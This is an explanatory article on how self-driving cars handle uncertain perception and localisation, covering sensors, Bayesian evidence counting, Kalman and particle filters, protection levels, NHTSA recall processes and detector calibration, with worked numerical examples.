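# Self-driving cars and uncertain perception: where probabilistic methods work and where they fail

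## What a self-driving car infers from its sensors, and how probability enters

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake, either supervised by a human driver or with no driver. Experiments with such cars date back to the 1950s. Since 2020, Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, has offered driverless taxi rides in limited areas of some American cities. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a system that steers and brakes while the human driver stays responsible.

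The sensors on both companies' cars record pixel brightnesses, laser echoes and radio echoes, and the software has to infer from these that, for example, a pedestrian is standing 30 metres ahead. Quite different scenes can produce nearly the same signals, so the inference is uncertain. Engineers use probability to express how uncertain it is and to combine one piece of evidence with the next.

### What the sensors measure

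A camera records the light that reaches each pixel, so it is good for reading signs and signals and for telling a cyclist from a pedestrian. But a single camera does not measure distance. A nearby child and a more distant adult can cover the same pixels, so software has to infer distance from cues such as familiar sizes, perspective and texture. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026), recent neural networks rival distance-measuring sensors at this task in ordinary conditions. In unfamiliar light, the same networks can return a wrong distance with high confidence, and nothing in the output marks it as wrong. A camera can also record a lit LED traffic signal as dark, because the lamp pulses and a short exposure can fall in its off phase.

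Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. If an echo returns after a time τ, the reflecting surface lies at range R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light and the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means a surface 30 metres away. The echoes form a cloud of points with precise positions but no labels, so software must separate the points on a pedestrian from those on the hedge behind. Ordinary pulsed lidar does not measure speed directly. A newer and more expensive type sweeps the laser's frequency to measure the speed of each point towards or away from the car.

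Automotive radar does something similar with radio waves, mostly between 76 and 81 gigahertz. It measures range, and also speed along the line of sight from the Doppler shift of the echo. Its range resolution is roughly c/(2B), where B is the width of the frequency sweep, so a sweep of 1 gigahertz can separate two objects 15 centimetres apart in range. Radar is weaker at measuring direction. A good current unit resolves about 1° horizontally, which is 1.75 metres at a range of 100 metres, so a pedestrian beside a parked van may merge with the van. A pedestrian who crosses at a right angle to the beam also shows almost no Doppler shift.

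Fog, rain and glare impair some of these sensors more than others, which is one reason many manufacturers fit more than one kind. But the raw measurements don't include what matters most for driving. The car has to infer the outline of an object, the free space around it and the intention of a person at the kerb.

### One pedestrian, from signal to braking

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into a street in Santa Monica, California, from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Many self-driving systems divide the work among modules, which would process data about a child like this one in roughly the following order.

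While the SUV hides the child, which engineers call occlusion, the sensors receive little or nothing from the child. When a head and a shoulder clear the bonnet, a patch of pixels changes and a few laser points come back from somewhere new. The detection module turns this into a box with a label and a score, perhaps "pedestrian, 0.6", and a fusion step matches the camera's box with the lidar points that seem to belong to it. The tracking module links successive detections into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed, type and probability of existing. Meanwhile, a localisation module estimates where the car is on its map. The prediction module forecasts several paths, since the child may run on, stop or turn back, and assigns a probability to each. The planning module compares the car's possible manoeuvres with those forecasts, and the control module converts the choice into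 brake pressure.

*A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* puts the control loop at 100 to 200 milliseconds, and at 17 mph a car covers 0.8 to 1.5 metres in that time. Braking hard from 17 to 6 mph, at 7 m/s², takes about 3.6 metres. Waiting one or two more cycles for better evidence would therefore use up much of the distance in which braking helps. The braking Waymo describes would have removed seven-eighths of the car's kinetic energy, but that figure relies on the company's own account, and two federal agencies have opened investigations of the collision.

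A module can also pass on an error without indicating its size. The survey describes one such case. Suppose the camera and lidar have drifted 1° out of alignment, which displaces objects by 1.75 metres at a range of 100 metres. The fusion step then attaches the wrong laser points to a pedestrian whom the camera has detected correctly. Because the combined evidence looks consistent, the tracker reports a precise position. The forecasts are then too narrow, and the planner accepts a gap in traffic that is too small, although no module between the sensors and the brakes has reported anything unusual.

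### Driver assistance, automated driving and the operating domain

What happens when the inference fails depends on whether a human is supposed to be watching. The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from a body of automotive and aerospace engineers. It defines six levels. At Level 0, the human does all the sustained driving. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature controls both. These are driver-assistance systems, and the human must supervise them by monitoring them, correcting them and doing the rest of the driving. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is engaged and is called an automated driving system. At Level 3, a person must still take over on request. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk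 condition by itself, meaning a stable state such as a stop in a safe place. A Level 5 system has no limits on where it can drive.

Tesla's FSD is a Level 2 system, and Waymo's taxis operate at Level 4. These levels classify sustained automation, so they don't cover automatic emergency braking, which intervenes briefly and then leaves the driver in charge.

The levels describe roles, and drivers keep their role even when they neglect it. A driver who stops watching the road during Level 1 cruise control is still the driver. SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a one-page chart for general readers, applies the same rule to everyone who uses a supervised feature, "even if your feet are off the pedals". So when a Level 2 car fails to detect a pedestrian, the human is supposed to catch the error if there is time, but a driverless taxi has no driver to catch it.

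Developers also design every feature below Level 5 for particular roads, speeds, weather and times, known in standards as the feature's operational design domain. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle designed to drive only within one military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* treats the level and the domain together as the developer's promise to the public about what a feature can do.

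Keeping that promise requires perception too. One of the standard's examples is a Level 3 highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. It may follow the map or the car ahead through a short stretch of worn paint, but if the lines stay hidden, it must signal the human to take over. The car has to use the same sensors, whose view is getting worse, to infer that it is leaving its domain.

### Bayes' rule and an obstacle in the lane

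Bayes' rule states how a probability should change when evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor on the right is the odds before the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how often such evidence occurs when the claim is true divided by how often it occurs when the claim is false.

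Suppose the software divides the lane ahead into cells, each with a 1% chance of holding an obstacle. The detector reports an obstacle in 90% of the cells that hold one and misses the other 10%. It also gives false alarms, reporting an obstacle in 5% of empty cells. A more sensitive setting generally gives fewer misses but more false alarms. Misses can lead to collisions, and false alarms can cause needless braking with traffic close behind.

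The detector fires once. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18, so the odds of an obstacle rise from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of about 15%. Many people expect something nearer 90%, but most firings come from empty cells because there are so many more of them. Of 10,000 cells, 100 hold an obstacle and produce 90 firings, while the 9,900 empty cells produce 495, so only 90 of the 585 firings are real.

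Now the detector fires again. If the second firing is independent of the first, meaning that a false alarm in one frame makes a false alarm in the next no more likely, it multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 324:99, a probability of about 77%. But suppose glare from low sun on wet asphalt caused the first firing and is still there in the next frame. If the glare would make the detector fire again with or without an obstacle, the second firing has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 15%.

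Real detectors tend to fall between these cases. Suppose half of the false alarms come from lasting glare, which makes the detector fire in every frame, and half come from unrelated flickers. Suppose also that detections of real obstacles are still independent from frame to frame. The probability of an obstacle is then as follows.

| Firings in a row | Independent errors | Half the false alarms from lasting glare | Later firings copy the first |
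|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 77% | 24% | 15% |
| 3 | 98% | 23% | 15% |

The middle column is the worrying one because even partial dependence removes most of what the extra firings seemed to add. An engineer who multiplies by 18 each time will get 98% when the correct answer is 23%. A system or its assessors can make the same mistake whenever they count evidence more than once, whether it comes from successive frames, two sensors in one fog bank or a thousand cars running the same software.

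The table also shows that a probability can mislead when the list of possibilities behind it is incomplete. The 98% is calculated correctly, but the calculation divides all the probability between "obstacle" and "empty road with random flickers". Lasting glare is not on the list, so evidence for glare counts as evidence for an obstacle. Object classifiers can go wrong in the same way. If a network must choose among car, truck, cyclist, pedestrian and background, it has to give a horse-drawn carriage one of those labels. A score of 90% for "truck" would then mean only that "truck" fit better than the other four labels.

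### Noise, ignorance and change

Engineers distinguish two sources of uncertainty because they call for different remedies. Measurement noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from the sensor and the scene, and more training data would not remove it. For example, a pedestrian 150 metres away at dusk may cover only a handful of grainy pixels, and training cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded. A better sensor or a closer look will help.

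Model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty) arises because the model was trained on too few examples of a certain kind of input. The car may have a sharp, well-lit view of a man carrying a mattress on his head, but the network may still do badly because its training images contained hardly any such people. Adding more of these images to the training data helps in a way that a better camera does not.

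The third term, distribution shift, is a difference between the inputs a car encounters on the road and those used for training or calibration (matching stated confidence to observed frequency). For example, a company might train its detector on city streets and then send the car down country lanes, which have unmarked edges and unfamiliar obstacles. Shift usually raises model uncertainty, but the network's reported confidence may not fall. The error rates that engineers measured beforehand may also no longer apply. In the obstacle example, stronger glare on a new road might raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. After a single firing, the probability of an obstacle would then be about 4%, but the software would still compute 15%.

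If the noise in range readings is random and independent, averaging 100 readings cuts the typical error to a tenth. Averaging does not reduce bias, such as the error from the misaligned camera described earlier, because every reading is wrong in the same direction. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* describes such systematic errors as especially hazardous, because filters that assume errors average to zero cannot detect them.

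### How US recalls and defect investigations work

Much of the public evidence about failures on the road comes from the files of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US. According to an NHTSA report on its defects office, federal law requires a manufacturer to notify the agency of any safety defect that involves an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury, and owners receive a free repair or other remedy. This process is called a safety recall. The manufacturer can start a recall or the agency can order one, and NHTSA requires a public report in either case. Honigman's *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, a law firm's guide for the industry, notes that the vast majority of recent recalls began with little or no involvement from the agency.

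The repair for a recalled self-driving car is often a software update, and the car need not leave the road. Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026. One concerned intersections where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished that update on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the company was still working on a remedy and had halted freeway driving.

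Recall reports are useful because they describe what went wrong, though in the manufacturer's words. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), submitted in May, Waymo wrote that on faster roads its car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". This suggests that the system detected the water but chose the wrong action, so a better detector alone might not have helped. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the report and recorded that every affected car had received an interim remedy of tighter weather limits and new maps by 20 April.

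NHTSA's own inquiries are defect investigations, and its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* lists four types. A defect petition is an outside request for an investigation, and the agency aims to deal with the request within four months. In a preliminary evaluation, the agency looks into whether a defect may exist, with a target of eight months. In an engineering analysis, it examines the problem in more depth, with a target of 18 months. In a recall query, it checks whether an earlier recall worked, also with a target of eight months.

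NHTSA doesn't need a set number of complaints to open an investigation. It opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo after a media report that one car had failed to remain stopped for a school bus. Waymo issued a software update late in 2025, and in November 2026 the agency opened a recall query because cars had kept passing stopped buses. Files like these can show that a failure occurred, and sometimes how, but not how often it occurs per mile, because they draw on complaints, news reports and crash notifications and don't count uneventful trips.

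Tesla's case shows how long the process can take. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD in poor visibility in October 2024, after four reported crashes. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis 17 months later, in March 2026 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the upgrade is a sign that the agency has found enough to suggest a real and significant problem. It is not a finding that a defect exists. The analysis focuses on whether the system can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver in time (NHTSA, 2026).

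NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD in low visibility covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The agency also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine incidents.

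## Estimating the car's own position

Self-driving software can't use a stored map of a city's lane lines, kerbs and traffic signals until the localisation module has worked out where the car is on it. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues at Ford, 2019) uses US lane widths, road curvature and vehicle sizes to calculate how accurate this position must be. The sideways error must stay within 0.57 metres on a freeway and 0.29 metres on a local street. The team would allow about one failure per 100 million hours of driving.

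According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, ordinary satellite positioning is accurate to 2 to 5 metres under an open sky, so it cannot meet these limits alone. Cars add wheel sensors and an inertial measurement unit, whose accelerometers and gyroscopes sense changes in motion. Many also match lidar or camera data to the map.

Localisation is the clearest success of probabilistic methods in self-driving. A car's motion follows fairly simple physics, so software can predict its next position well. Engineers can also check the estimates afterwards against a more accurate reference.

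### Predicting and correcting

Most localisers repeat two steps many times a second. The prediction step moves the last estimate forward using the wheel and inertial sensors, and increases the uncertainty because their readings contain errors. The correction step compares the prediction with a new measurement and moves the estimate towards that measurement. The Kalman filter does both steps with a few lines of arithmetic, assuming that motion and measurements are linear and errors are Gaussian (they follow a bell curve).

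Suppose the software predicts that the car is 100 metres along a road, with a variance of 4, which means a typical error of 2 metres. A satellite fix then puts the car at 103 metres, with a variance of 1. If P is the variance of the prediction and R that of the measurement, the filter computes a weight, the gain:

K = P / (P + R) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

The new estimate is 100 + 0.8 × (103 − 100) = 102.4 metres, and its variance is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8. This variance is smaller than either input variance because two sources with independent errors carry more information than one.

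The formula for the variance does not use the measured positions. The filter would give 0.8 even if the fix had put the car at 110 metres, so engineers add a separate consistency check. The prediction and the fix differ by 3 metres. If both variances are right, that difference should have a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. Dividing the squared difference by this variance gives a score of 9/5 = 1.8. When the errors are Gaussian and the variances are right, the score is below 3.84 in 95% of cases, so the fix passes. A fix at 110 metres would score 100/5 = 20, and the software would reject it.

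The 95% limit also rejects one good measurement in 20, which is too many for some systems. In *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a localiser on Hong Kong roads. On the main route it used about 16 satellite ranges every second, so the 95% limit would have rejected at least one good range in most seconds. The team instead rejected only differences of more than five standard deviations, a score of 25, so a jump that scored 20 would have passed.

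No limit works well against an error that grows slowly. Suppose reflections push each satellite fix half a metre further forward than the last, and the variance grows from 0.8 back to 4 between fixes, so the gain stays at 0.8. Without random noise, each fix then lies only about 0.6 metres ahead of the prediction and scores about 0.08. After 20 fixes the satellite error has reached 10 metres, as large as the jump that failed the check. The estimate is now 9.9 metres wrong, but the filter still reports a typical error of 0.9 metres.

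### Kalman filters, particle filters and graphs

A Kalman filter describes the car's position with a single bell curve, so it needs little memory or computation. The basic filter assumes linear relationships, but turning cars and satellite geometry are not linear, so engineers commonly use one of two variants. The extended Kalman filter replaces each curved relationship with a straight line that fits near the current estimate. The unscented Kalman filter passes a few chosen points through the exact equations and fits a new bell curve to the results.

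A single bell curve poorly describes the position of a car that could be on either of two parallel streets. *Map-Based Probabilistic Visual Self-Localization* (2016) describes a system that located a car using only two cameras and a road map, even in grids like Manhattan's, where many routes contain the same turns. A particle filter can handle this ambiguity because it keeps many guesses, called particles. It moves each particle according to the predicted motion, weights it by how well it fits the latest measurement, then copies the heavy particles and drops the light ones. In *Monte Carlo Localization in Outdoor Terrains using Multi-Level Surface Maps*, Kümmerle, Triebel and colleagues used this method to estimate an outdoor robot's three position and three orientation coordinates. But each extra coordinate requires many more particles, and if none is near the truth, the filter may settle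 on a wrong answer.

Graph optimisation treats the car's last several positions as unknowns and each measurement as a constraint on them, then searches for the positions that best fit all the constraints. It can therefore use measurements that arrive late and revise an earlier position if later measurements contradict it. It needs more computation than a Kalman filter, though this matters less than it used to. Hu and colleagues kept a 15-second window of positions, and a desktop computer took about 7 milliseconds for each one-second update, including the safety checks described below.

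*A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* describes Kalman and particle filters as the standard methods in production systems and graphs as the preferred method for building maps over long drives. A car with a good starting position and frequent satellite fixes rarely needs a particle filter's many guesses about its position, but a car that starts up in an underground garage might.

### Stanley and the desert races

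The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) gave these methods an early public test in its Grand Challenge. In March 2004, 15 driverless vehicles set out on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert, and none covered more than 5% of it. When DARPA repeated the challenge in October 2005, five of 23 vehicles finished. A Stanford team won with Stanley, a converted Volkswagen Touareg that finished in 6 hours and 54 minutes (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, *Stanley*, 2006).

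Stanley's unscented Kalman filter estimated 15 quantities 100 times a second: the car's position, velocity and orientation, and the biases of its inertial sensors. While satellite signals were available, the filter assumed the car could move in any direction, because tyres slip on sand. During an outage, it switched to a stricter model in which the car could move only in the direction it pointed, and the software cut the top speed to 10 mph. In a test on a paved road, the error was 1.7 metres after 1.3 kilometres without satellite signals.

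Uncertainty in Stanley's pose (its position and orientation) also affected its search for obstacles. The roof lasers scanned the ground up to 30 metres ahead. At that range, an error of 0.5° in the car's pitch shifts the apparent height of the ground by 26 centimetres, and Stanley treated any step of more than 15 centimetres as an obstacle. With this rule, the software marked 12.6% of drivable ground as blocked, and the false obstacles were sometimes bad enough to force the car off the road.

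Thrun and colleagues noticed that the false steps were largest between laser points measured at different times, because the pose error had drifted in between. They modelled this drift by making the variance of the height difference between two points grow in proportion to the time between them, so a step between an old point and a new one was weaker evidence of an obstacle. On separate test data, the false-obstacle rate fell from 12.6% to 0.002%. The share of off-road ground marked as blocked hardly changed, from 22.6% to 22.0%, so the software had not simply stopped reporting obstacles. But the team had also used recorded human driving to tune the settings, including the height threshold, so the improvement can't be credited to the probabilistic model alone.

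During the race, the stream of laser data stalled 17 times, for between 0.3 and 1.1 seconds. The delayed data received the wrong time stamps, which made phantom obstacles appear on Stanley's map. The car swerved noticeably in four of these cases and once drove briefly onto the bank beside the track. The drift model described how the pose error grows between two scans, but it assumed that both scans were timed correctly, which was not true when the data stalled.

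### Matching laser data to a map

Driving on city streets requires more precise positioning than driving in the desert did. Levinson, Montemerlo and Thrun (2007), in *Map-Based Precision Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments*, combined satellite, inertial, wheel and lidar data into a detailed road map that a car could use to locate itself. Their map stored one fixed brightness for each patch of ground. Levinson and Thrun (2010), in *Robust Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments Using Probabilistic Maps*, stored both the average brightness of the infrared laser echoes from each 15-by-15-centimetre patch and the variance of that brightness.

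The software uses the variance to decide how much to trust each patch. Plain asphalt looks much the same on every pass, so its variance is low. A patch that other cars drove over during mapping has a high variance, so the software gives a mismatch there little weight. It doesn't have to identify those cars and delete them from the map.

To find the car, the software collects recent laser echoes into a small grid of the same kind and tries shifting it by various distances east and north. For each shift, it multiplies together the probabilities of the measured brightness values, given the map, and then multiplies the result by the plausibility of the shift, given the satellite fix and the previous estimate. The satellite fix narrows the search to a few metres, so the software can score every possible shift. Levinson and Thrun chose this exhaustive method, called a histogram filter, over a particle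 filter because it could not omit candidates near the true position.

Multiplying thousands of probabilities produces too much confidence when their errors are related, as with glare in successive camera frames. Suppose each of 1,000 patches favours one shift over another by 1.05 to 1. If the patches are independent, the combined odds are more than 10²¹ to 1. But a miscalibrated laser distorts many patches in the same way, so such confidence would be unjustified. Levinson and Thrun therefore raised the product to a power below one. With a power of 0.01, the odds shrink to about 1.6 to 1. This correction is rough because the right power depends on how strongly the errors are related, which can change from street to street.

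In their main test, the researchers mapped a large city block in July and drove around it for ten minutes in dense traffic in September. Map matching cut the typical error from 66 to 9 centimetres sideways and from 87 to 12 centimetres along the road. It also removed a steady offset of about 75 centimetres along the road. The car later drove several hundred miles on urban roads, some only 10 feet wide, without a localisation failure.

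Those errors were measured against a slower, more thorough alignment of the same laser data, so an error common to both methods would not show up. If the sideways errors follow a bell curve, the 9-centimetre figure implies that 95% of them lie within about 18 centimetres. That would meet Reid and colleagues' 95% limit of 20 centimetres for freeways, but not their limit of 10 centimetres for local streets. Ten minutes of driving is also too little to show whether failures are as rare as one in 100 million hours.

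### Reflections, snow and tunnels

Satellite positioning has improved since then, but the results vary widely with the equipment and the street. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* cites a receiver with an inertial unit and a live correction service whose horizontal error among tall buildings was below 0.2 metres more than 96% of the time. Hu and colleagues used satellite ranges with only the standard broadcast corrections. In one of Hong Kong's densest districts, adding the inertial unit and the graph reduced their typical horizontal error from 15.1 metres to 5.0 metres, which is still wider than a lane.

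Tall buildings cause errors when they block a satellite's direct signal and the receiver picks up a reflection from another wall instead. The reflected path is longer, so the satellite seems metres or tens of metres too far away. According to the survey, such a signal can be strong enough to pass the receiver's usual quality checks. The error is always positive and can persist while the car waits at a light, so it is neither Gaussian nor independent from one second to the next.

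On the longer of the two Hong Kong drives, 22 kilometres on more open roads, the filter's reported error was far too small. The position estimate was on average 7.2 metres too far north, with a scatter around that average of only 1.4 metres. Satellite positioning alone gave almost the same offset, so the fusion had not caused it. Hu and colleagues suspect slowly changing errors in the satellite ranges, such as delays in the upper atmosphere that the broadcast corrections miss. Their figures imply that the software reported a typical horizontal error of about 2.2 metres. The actual error was more than three times the reported figure in 79% of estimates, compared with about 0.3% expected if the errors were Gaussian and their size were reported correctly.

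The team also injected faults into recorded data, with results that resemble the one-dimensional example. When one satellite's range jumped by 60 metres, the screening removed it at once. When the error instead grew by 2 metres a second, up to 80 metres, the test for faulty satellites reached only 73% of its alarm threshold, so it raised no alarm. Earlier faulty readings were still in the 15-second window and pulled the estimate the same way, so removing only the newest reading revealed only part of the error. The position error still stayed within the software's calculated bound, but Hu and colleagues caution that one test doesn't establish protection in general.

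Map matching works without satellite signals once it has a rough starting point, but it relies on the road looking as it did when the mapping car passed. Resurfacing changes the brightness of every patch in a lane, and snow hides the markings. Levinson and Thrun set a minimum variance for every patch so that a repainted line could not outweigh everything else, and their car stayed in its lane on a Manhattan avenue whose layout had changed considerably since the mapping. They accepted that severe enough changes in weather or layout would still make the method fail. Even a perfect position on the map doesn't show whether the road ahead has closed since it was mapped.

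In a straight, featureless tunnel, a laser scan fits the map equally well at many points, so matching the two can show the car's sideways position but not how far it has travelled. Satellite signals don't reach into the tunnel, so the car has to estimate distance from its wheel and inertial sensors, whose errors build up. An accelerometer that reads 0.01 m/s² too high, about a thousandth of gravity, produces a position error of 18 metres after one minute if nothing corrects it. Wheel sensors limit this drift, as they did on Stanley, unless the wheels slip.

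### Protection levels and what they assume

Since a filter's reported variance can be far too small, safety engineers ask for a protection level, which is a bound on the position error with a stated risk of being exceeded, such as one in 10 million. The software compares it with an alert limit, the largest error that the driving task can tolerate. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the software treats the position as unavailable for that task, even if it is accurate. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) traces the idea to aviation, where pilots need a warning before they rely on a bad satellite position.

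In the one-dimensional example, the variance of 0.8 gives a standard deviation of 0.89 metres. A Gaussian error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations, in either direction, once in 10 million times, so the protection level would be about 4.8 metres. For the protection level to fall below the freeway limit of 0.57 metres at the same risk, the standard deviation would have to be under 11 centimetres.

This simple bound leaves out faults and lasting biases. The method that Hu and colleagues adapted from aviation starts with a list of possible faults, such as one bad satellite, two bad satellites or a fault across a whole satellite system. For each fault, the software calculates the position without the suspect satellites and compares it with the position from all of them. If the two differ by more than a threshold T, it withdraws the protection level. Otherwise it looks for the smallest bound L, separately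 for each direction, that keeps the total risk within the allowance:

2Q((L − b₀)/σ₀) + Σ pₘ Q((L − Tₘ − bₘ)/σₘ) ≤ allowed risk

Q(x) is the chance that a standard Gaussian error exceeds x. The first term covers normal operation, where σ₀ is the reported standard deviation and b₀ allows for lasting biases of up to 2 metres in each satellite range. Each term in the sum covers one fault m and multiplies its probability, pₘ, by the chance that the error exceeds L without the comparison raising an alarm. bₘ and σₘ are the corresponding values for the position calculated without the suspect satellites.

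*Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) identifies four assumptions behind such a calculation: the model of ordinary errors, the dependence between errors, the list of faults and the probability of each fault. If any of them is wrong, the software can do the arithmetic correctly and still produce an unreliable bound. When researchers in the Hong Kong study left faults across whole satellite systems off the list, the unlisted faults had a combined probability of about 3 in 10,000. That exceeded the total allowance of 1 in 10 million, so no protection level was possible.

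The model of ordinary errors matters just as much. Reid and colleagues give two limits on sideways position error for freeways, 0.20 metres for 95% of the time and 0.57 metres for the extreme cases. The ratio between them is close to the ratio, under a Gaussian, between the error exceeded 5% of the time and the error exceeded once in 100 million. A localiser that makes large errors more often than a Gaussian predicts could meet the first limit in every test and still break the second far too often. Engineers can guard against this by assuming a wider Gaussian than their data suggest, but Yan and colleagues point out that this inflates the protection levels, so the system is available less often.

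On both Hong Kong drives, every valid protection level covered the true error. But the alert limit was 15 metres, about 26 times the freeway limit of Reid's team, and in the dense district the horizontal protection level was valid and within that limit only 21% of the time. Withholding the position the rest of the time was right, since the error there reached 56 metres at one point, but a car needs a usable position for far more of the trip than that.

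The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. The two drives produced 2,551 valid bounds, one per second, but the errors changed so slowly that Hu and colleagues count only 24 independent horizontal samples on the first drive and 44 on the second. If n independent samples contain no failures, the failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. For 44 samples that limit is 7%, far above the target of one in 10 million. Confirming the target by counting alone would take 30 million independent samples without a failure, or about 52 years of continuous driving at the first drive's rate of one sample every 55 seconds.

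Engineers have less experience with such bounds for lidar and cameras. Aviation has monitored satellite positioning in this way for decades, but *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* notes that research on other sensors has intensified only in recent years. The fault list for a lidar map would need a probability for a resurfaced lane or a snowfall, and a figure from one city may not hold in another. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), a proposal to track vehicles through road tunnels with cameras and fibre-optic acoustic sensors, treats its error limit as only a "candidate" bound. It would become a protection level only after tests had shown how often the bound holds, how often the system wrongly reports that it is safe, and how quickly it raises an alarm.

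## Detecting objects and stating how certain the detection is

Pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles aren't on the car's map, so the detection module has to find them in every frame. Most detectors are neural networks that take a camera image or a lidar point cloud and return a list of boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. The network learns to produce this score in training, whereas a Kalman filter calculates its variance from explicit assumptions about noise. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the score equals the probability that the detection is correct.

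A typical network considers thousands of candidate boxes. For each candidate and class it computes a number z, the logit, and converts it into a score:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training raises z for candidates that match a labelled object and lowers it for the others. A large network can fit almost all of its training labels, after which it can reduce its training loss only by making its scores more extreme. Its scores on new images also become more extreme, even though it still makes mistakes on them. After scoring, the software deletes duplicate boxes and any box that scores below a chosen threshold.

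*A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) separates uncertainty about an object's class from uncertainty about the position and size of its box. Hess (2025), in *Pensieve Perception*, adds uncertainty about the number of objects. If the detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no box, so there is no low score to signal the miss. Uncertainty about the number also complicates testing, because testers must decide which predicted box belongs to which real object before scoring the detector. Hess criticises one earlier measure for favouring small objects and another for matching boxes by ad hoc rules. His alternative treats the detector's whole output as a probability distribution over sets of objects, so it includes uncertainty about the number of objects as well as about each object.

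### Calibration error

To check the scores, engineers run the detector on labelled data, sort the detections into bins by score, and compare each bin's average score with the share of its detections that were right. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, use this formula for the detection expected calibration error:

D-ECE = Σ w_b |s̄_b − π_b|

Here s̄_b is the average score in bin b, π_b is the share of correct detections in that bin, and w_b is the bin's share of all detections.

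Suppose one bin holds 1,000 detections with an average score of 0.90, and 780 of them are right. The gap is 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12. If the test produced 10,000 detections, the bin has a weight of 0.1 and adds 0.012 to the total. The gap is too large to be chance, because the sampling error for 1,000 independent detections is only about 0.013. With 20 detections, the sampling error would be about 0.09, which makes calibration hard to measure for rare objects in rare weather.

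The result also depends on which detections count as correct. Beemelmanns and colleagues use nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and accept a detection if its centre lies within 2 metres of the true centre. A predicted box could pass this test without touching the pedestrian it is meant to mark. They therefore also compute a version that gives partial credit, falling from 1 for a perfect position to 0 at 2 metres. If the 780 correct detections were each half a metre off, each would earn 0.75, so the bin's average would be 0.585 and the gap would grow from 0.12 to 0.315.

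Detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) does not count missed objects, because it averages only over the boxes the detector returned. A detector that finds one pedestrian in ten can therefore have a D-ECE of zero.

### Correcting scores and predicting box errors

Temperature scaling is the easiest correction. Engineers divide every logit by one number, the temperature T, before converting it into a score. They choose T on labelled data kept out of training. In the example, a score of 0.90 corresponds to a logit of 2.20, and a score of 0.78 to 1.27, so T = 2.20/1.27 ≈ 1.74 would correct that bin. The same temperature lowers a score of 0.99 to about 0.93 and a score of 0.60 to about 0.56.

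Temperature scaling adds almost no computation and works well when an otherwise good detector is consistently overconfident. But it preserves the order of the scores, so a false alarm that scored higher than a real pedestrian still does. It also applies the same correction to every input. If fog makes the detector more overconfident, a temperature fitted in clear weather will be too low to correct it fully.

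Beemelmanns and colleagues try to make the correction depend on the input. Their detector represents each possible object internally as a vector of 256 numbers. They fit a density model to the vectors that led to correct detections in the training data, then adjust the temperature according to how typical a new vector is. Methods for flagging unknown objects use similar measures of typicality. The team reports better calibration than with standard corrections for a camera detector and a lidar detector, in familiar and shifted conditions.

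For box positions, engineers can add a small output to the network that predicts a variance, σ², for each coordinate. Training then minimises

L = (x̂ − x)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

where x̂ is the predicted coordinate and x the true one. The first term punishes errors that are large compared with σ, and the second punishes a needlessly large σ. Suppose the box is half a metre off. Predicting σ = 0.5 metres gives a loss of −0.19, while σ = 0.1 gives 10.2 and σ = 2 gives 0.72. The network does best when σ matches the size of its typical error on inputs of that kind.

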